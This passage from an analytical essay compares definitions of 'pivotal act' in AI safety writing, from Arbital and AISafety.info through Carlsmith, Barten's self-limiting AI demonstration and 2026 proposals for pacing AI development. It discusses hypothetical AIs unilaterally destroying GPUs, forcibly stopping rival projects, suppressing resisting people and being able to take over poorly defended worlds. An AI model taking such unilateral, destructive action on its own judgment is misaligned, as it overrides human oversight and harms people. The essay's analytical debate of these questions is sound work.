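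If there is a 20 percent chance of that, humanity's chance of a good future has still risen from nearly zero to 80 percent. Launching Dave's AI was therefore a pivotal act by any reasonable reading of Arbital's definition. But it didn't buy ample time, because researchers are racing to find the flaw and may not succeed.

The scenario is good evidence about the definition but, as Cederborg recognised, weaker evidence for his research programme. He had wanted to warn about a likely outcome worse than extinction, but the scenario involves a small chance of a moderately bad one. To make the act clearly pivotal, he had to assume that researchers had done nearly all the work on targets before Dave launched anything.

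### Shutdown, time and odds

Under Arbital's definition, an act is pivotal if it greatly improves humanity's odds, whether or not it stops all rivals by force or gains ample time. An act can also do either or both of those without improving the odds enough to be pivotal.

| Act | Forcibly stops all rivals | Gains ample time | Greatly improves the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lab's AI blocks every other project until researchers have solved alignment, and the lab waits too | Yes | Yes | Yes |
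| Dave's AI | Yes | No | Yes |
| A lab's AI permanently prevents all superintelligence, including the good kind | Yes | Yes | No |
| A lab's AI stops every rival, and the lab at once launches a Sovereign with goals that nobody has checked | Yes | No | Not necessarily |
| A limited AI uploads fifty researchers | No | Yes | Yes |
| Somebody publishes an easy alignment method that every lab adopts | No | No | Yes |
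| Every lab voluntarily stops for fifty years, and nobody works on alignment | No | Yes | No |
| Someone cures cancer | No | No | No |

A shutdown need not be pivotal if the lab behind it then launches unchecked goals. Suppose humanity had a 10 percent chance of a good future while the labs were racing. One lab stops the others, its factions quarrel, and within a month the strongest faction launches a Sovereign. If goals chosen in such a hurry have a 12 percent chance of being good ones, the shutdown has improved humanity's chances by only two percentage points. Arbital's card that adds one point to a 50 percent chance isn't pivotal, and a gain of two points isn't much larger.

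The easy alignment method is a pivotal act that buys no time. Suppose every lab is six months from AGI and the method takes a week to apply. The labs all adopt it without slowing down, and AGI arrives on the same day it would have otherwise, but the chance of a good future rises from 10 percent to 90 percent.

Wentworth could reply that six months is now ample, since only a week's work remains. But the method shortened the work without buying any time, since the labs already had those six months. If an act qualifies whenever it leaves enough time for the remaining work, whether by adding time or by reducing the work, then "ample time" means little more than a good chance of success, which Arbital's definition already required.

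## 2025 and 2026: glossaries, persuasion and government limits

Someone who looks up "pivotal act" today may find the explainer site AISafety.info instead of the Arbital page. According to its entry, *What are "pivotal acts"?*, the term typically means using powerful AI to take a unilateral action intended to make an existential catastrophe from AI much less likely. The action would usually delay AI progress considerably or limit who can build dangerous AI. The entry's example is an AI that systematically destroys important computing hardware.

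AISafety.info's definition is close to the shutdown and delay senses but doesn't quite match either, since these acts usually achieve delay but don't have to. It differs most from Arbital's definition in that it depends on what somebody intends. Suppose a lab sends its AI to destroy all its rivals' chips, and the AI misses most of them and starts a war. This was a pivotal act by AISafety.info's definition, because the lab meant to reduce the risk, but not by Arbital's, because humanity's chances got worse.

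Not everyone agrees that a pivotal act has to be unilateral. One LessWrong commenter wrote that there is "nothing inherently unilateral about pivotal acts", and Arbital doesn't limit how many people can take part. Another commenter thought that a pivotal act the whole world agreed on would just be regulation, at least at first. Somebody would then have to enforce it, perhaps with nanobots, and the commenter considered using nanobots on a country outside the treaty to be essentially an act of war. So even an act that most governments support can be unilateral from the point of view of those that don't.

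### Whether the act needs an AI

According to AISafety.info's entry, Yudkowsky has stressed that a pivotal act must involve powerful AI, so a human attack on a single AI lab might count in typical use but not in his. This contradicts the entry's opening, where typical use also requires powerful AI.

It also doesn't fit the Arbital page. *Pivotal act* lists human intelligence enhancement first among potential pivotal acts, separately from the acts under limited AI. Yudkowsky did say in 2021 and 2022 that one of the first groups to have AGI would have to use it for the act, but only because he knew of nothing else that would work. That is a forecast, which could change without changing the definition.

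His forecast does seem to have changed. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith noted in *Paths and waystations in AI safety* (2025), MIRI wrote in January 2024 that Yudkowsky and Soares thought humanity shouldn't attempt alignment at its current level of ability. They wanted people to pursue cognitive enhancement instead, for instance through uploading, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted. If humans managed this without a powerful AI, it would be a pivotal act by Arbital's definition but not by AISafety.info's.

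The attack on one lab fails Yudkowsky's test for a simpler reason: the other labs would carry on. If six labs each had an independent 20 percent chance of building an AI that kills everyone, humanity's chance of survival would be 0.8⁶, or about 26 percent. With five labs, it would be about 33 percent. The attack would therefore improve the odds by about seven percentage points, before subtracting anything for the people hurt, the retaliation and the other labs' new reasons for secrecy. The attack would be no more pivotal if an AI carried it out.

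The *Pivotal act* page on Issa Rice's wiki would give a newcomer a different impression. Its two examples, melting all the GPUs and making progress on the full alignment problem faster than humans can, both come from the 2021 conversation between Ngo and Yudkowsky. Only the first stops anybody from building AI. A LessWrong commenter usually envisioned something like the second, which was to automate research and development in general, then alignment research, and so reach safety.

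### A thousand small improvements

Carlsmith's own definition is close to Arbital's. In two essays from March 2025, he describes a pivotal act as an action that people perform using AI systems and that "drastically improves the situation with respect to AI safety." Apart from requiring AI, this is roughly the positive sense. He doesn't mention force, rivals or delay.

Carlsmith mentions the term only to explain why he avoids it. In the first essay, he writes in a footnote that he has "a number of problems" with it. Three days later, in *AI for AI safety*, he moves the main one into the body text. He thinks looking for a single decisive act misleads people about what would make the world safe, because many actions by different people and AI systems could do it together. He calls this a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts" and credits the point to Paul Christiano.

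For example, AIs could find and fix security holes in the world's software, watch for other AIs that had escaped, or help governments design agreements they could verify. They could also do alignment research, the use Carlsmith considers most important. Each of these might reduce the risk only slightly, but the whole effort could still be pivotal by Arbital's definition, like one of Critch's pivotal processes. Carlsmith's objection is therefore mostly to the search for one big act.

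He also objects that talk of saving the world tends to assume that the world is doomed by default. He doesn't take that for granted, but in the second essay he says people can avoid this problem by considering only the cases in which doom is the default.

The second essay also bears on Yudkowsky's claim that no weak pivotal act exists. Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in which AIs can greatly improve humanity's ability to deal with the risk, but can't take over the world given the precautions people have taken. He admits that this range may not exist, or that labs may pass through it too quickly for it to be useful. Yudkowsky would presumably say that it doesn't exist, but he was asking whether an AI could be safe just because it was weak, whereas Carlsmith also counts outside precautions. People could widen the sweet spot by improving their defences, since an AI that could easily take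 over a badly defended world might be unable to take over a better defended one.

John Wentworth, commenting on the essay, objected to its picture of an AI developer that stays safe by keeping its AIs' abilities below the level it can handle. Different developers can handle different levels, and humanity's survival depends on all of them. This is the Lab B problem again, and Carlsmith had made much the same point in the first essay. It matters especially for an approach that relies on a thousand small improvements, because they have to reach the least careful developer as well as the most careful one.

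Chris Leong, a commenter on the first essay, proposed the term "endgame" for a situation in which AI poses almost no existential risk, either permanently or just long enough for people to plan the future carefully. The term avoids the argument over acts because it describes the result and leaves open who brings it about and in how many steps. It is narrower than "pivotal act", though, because an act can greatly improve the odds of an endgame without achieving one.

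### An AI that switches itself off

Otto Barten, who runs the Existential Risk Observatory, which informs the public about such risks, kept the term in 2025 but wanted a different act. He considered a world in which one AI improves itself very quickly, needs little computing power to do so, and becomes far more powerful than anything else. He treated "burn all GPUs" as the traditional proposal for such a world, along with a later version in which the AI subtly alters GPUs so that nobody can train an AI on them.

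Barten argued that both proposals leave out the core of the traditional pivotal act, which is social rather than technical. People whose GPUs had melted would build new ones, so the AI would have to keep stopping them. If nobody explained why, they would see this as an unacceptable restriction on their freedom and rebel, and the AI would have to suppress them permanently. Once an AI had that much control over humanity, he argued, destroying GPUs would be only one of many ways it could prevent a rival.

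Barten is right that destroying hardware once isn't enough, as Yudkowsky and others had already said. But the suppression need not last forever. Yudkowsky's ban was supposed to end when somebody unlocked it, and Arbital's "nice case" of preventing hostile superintelligences is explicitly temporary. It is also unclear why the group behind the ban couldn't explain itself. Some people would resist anyway, but some would also resist the regulation Barten prefers.

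His alternative is a "gentle foom" ("foom" is slang for an AI's sudden rise in ability). The AI would show what it could do without hurting anyone, and would try hard not to break laws or damage property. It would tell people that AI could destroy them and that they could do something about it, then switch itself off. Humanity would be free to decide whether to regulate AI and its hardware.

When Ngo suggested frightening demonstrations in 2021, Yudkowsky answered that persuading world leaders would take superhuman manipulation. Barten's AI would rely on an honest demonstration instead, which avoids the danger of manipulation but may not persuade enough people. The alignment problem is still severe. Like the AI in MIRI's strawberry test, Barten's AI has to do a single thing and stop, but it would be much more powerful than that test requires.

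Whether the demonstration would be pivotal in the positive sense depends on how people respond. Suppose humanity has a 10 percent chance of a good future without it. Afterwards there is a 30 percent chance that governments adopt lasting regulation, which raises the chance of a good future to 80 percent, and a 40 percent chance that nothing changes. There is also a 30 percent chance that governments, having seen that superintelligence works, race to build their own, and the chance of a good future falls to 2 percent. Then

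P(win) = 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.02 ≈ 0.29.

That nearly triples humanity's chances, which many people would call drastic. If lasting regulation is only 10 percent likely and a race is 50 percent likely, the result is 13 percent, which they probably wouldn't call drastic.

Barten's plan is most attractive to people who think humanity's chances are already poor. A more hopeful person might not want the demonstration at all. Suppose humanity starts with a 60 percent chance, regulation would raise it to 90 percent, and a race would lower it to 20. With the first set of probabilities for how governments respond, the demonstration would lower the overall chance slightly, to 57 percent.

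The demonstration wouldn't count as a pivotal act in the shutdown sense under any of these assumptions, because it stops nobody by force. It would count in the prevention sense only if the regulation worked. But it would meet AISafety.info's definition as soon as the AI acted, because a powerful AI would be acting alone to reduce the risk. Barten's use of the term is therefore legitimate, but whether his act meets Arbital's standard depends on politics.

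### From pivotal acts to pacing

Uses of "pivotal act" from 2026 are hard to find. Much of that year's public argument about slowing AI has been about "pacing", a less dramatic term. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It says society may need "the option to buy time", but does not yet call for a slowdown.

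In September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, went further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for AI's abilities to improve more slowly so that work on preventing the risks could keep up, and added that people must use the time wisely. Arnold had found such a purpose missing in 2022, when people called a delay pivotal without saying what it was for.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined possible legislation. Amodei still considered a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. One of his proposals was a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company could use a much stronger model to help develop the next one. A government agency could extend this period substantially.

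He also announced that Anthropic had delayed its next model's pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from enormous amounts of data. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him describing a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic delayed mainly to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers someone would need to steal to copy it. No incident had prompted the delay. A LessWrong commenter pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from making AI more capable to alignment and safety.

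### Testing the definitions on the delay

Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He was describing how far the delay might set Anthropic back. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) considers how much time the delay gains for everyone else, and reports a much smaller effect. The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, modelled the delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though Lifland thought this was slightly too low. Most of the six weeks wasn't lost because Anthropic's other research continued.

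The waiting period would do more, because it would apply to each new model. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has adopted as an experiment, would postpone it by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates are similar, but they aren't independent evidence, since both sets of estimates come from the same group's modelling.

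Amodei had written in September that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. If he is right, a measure that gained a year might be pivotal. A linear extrapolation from Gould and Bostock's two results suggests that companies would have to wait about six months after each AI model to gain that year, though the relationship may not stay linear over longer periods.

Lifland wanted much more. He thought making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, longer than the United States' lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. His main goal was to keep anyone from building existentially dangerous AI until people knew with high confidence how to do it safely. That goal matches the prevention sense of "pivotal act" almost word for word, and achieving it would also buy ample time.

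The table applies the six senses to these measures. The classification is neither Amodei's nor Lifland's.

| Sense | Anthropic's six-week delay | A 60-day wait for every US company | An international halt until AI is safe to build |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either-sign | No | Probably not | Yes, if it holds |
| Positive | No | Probably not | Yes, if it holds |
| Prevention | No | No | Yes, if it holds |
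| Shutdown | No | No | No, if countries join willingly |
| Delay | No | No, because it gains only months | Yes |
| Ample-time | No | Not by Lifland's estimate | Yes, if it holds |

By Arbital's standard, even a 1 percent delay in reaching dangerous capabilities isn't significant. A three-day delay would be 1 percent only if those capabilities were about 300 days away. If they are two years away, it is 0.4 percent.

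The delay could still be useful, because its main purpose was to make one model safer and harder to steal. If that raised humanity's chances by one percentage point, the delay would be well worth doing, but it wouldn't be pivotal by Arbital's standard. To meet that standard, the six-week delay would have to produce something far more important than a safer model, such as an alignment method that every company could use.

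Yudkowsky guarded the term against the kind of argument someone could still make for the delay, that it matters more than this because of the example it sets. Amodei believes in a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy one another's responsible practices, partly because job candidates tell the companies they turn down why they chose Anthropic. He says he has often seen companies do this. Other companies might also delay their own models, lawmakers might see that delays are tolerable, and the United States might then find it easier to reach an agreement with China. But if an agreement did follow and held, the pivotal act would be the agreement rather than the delay.

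The delay also makes AISafety.info's account of typical use look strange. By that account, an attack that set one lab back by six weeks might count as a pivotal act. Anthropic's self-imposed six-week delay postponed its next model just as much and did much less harm, but hardly anyone would call it pivotal.
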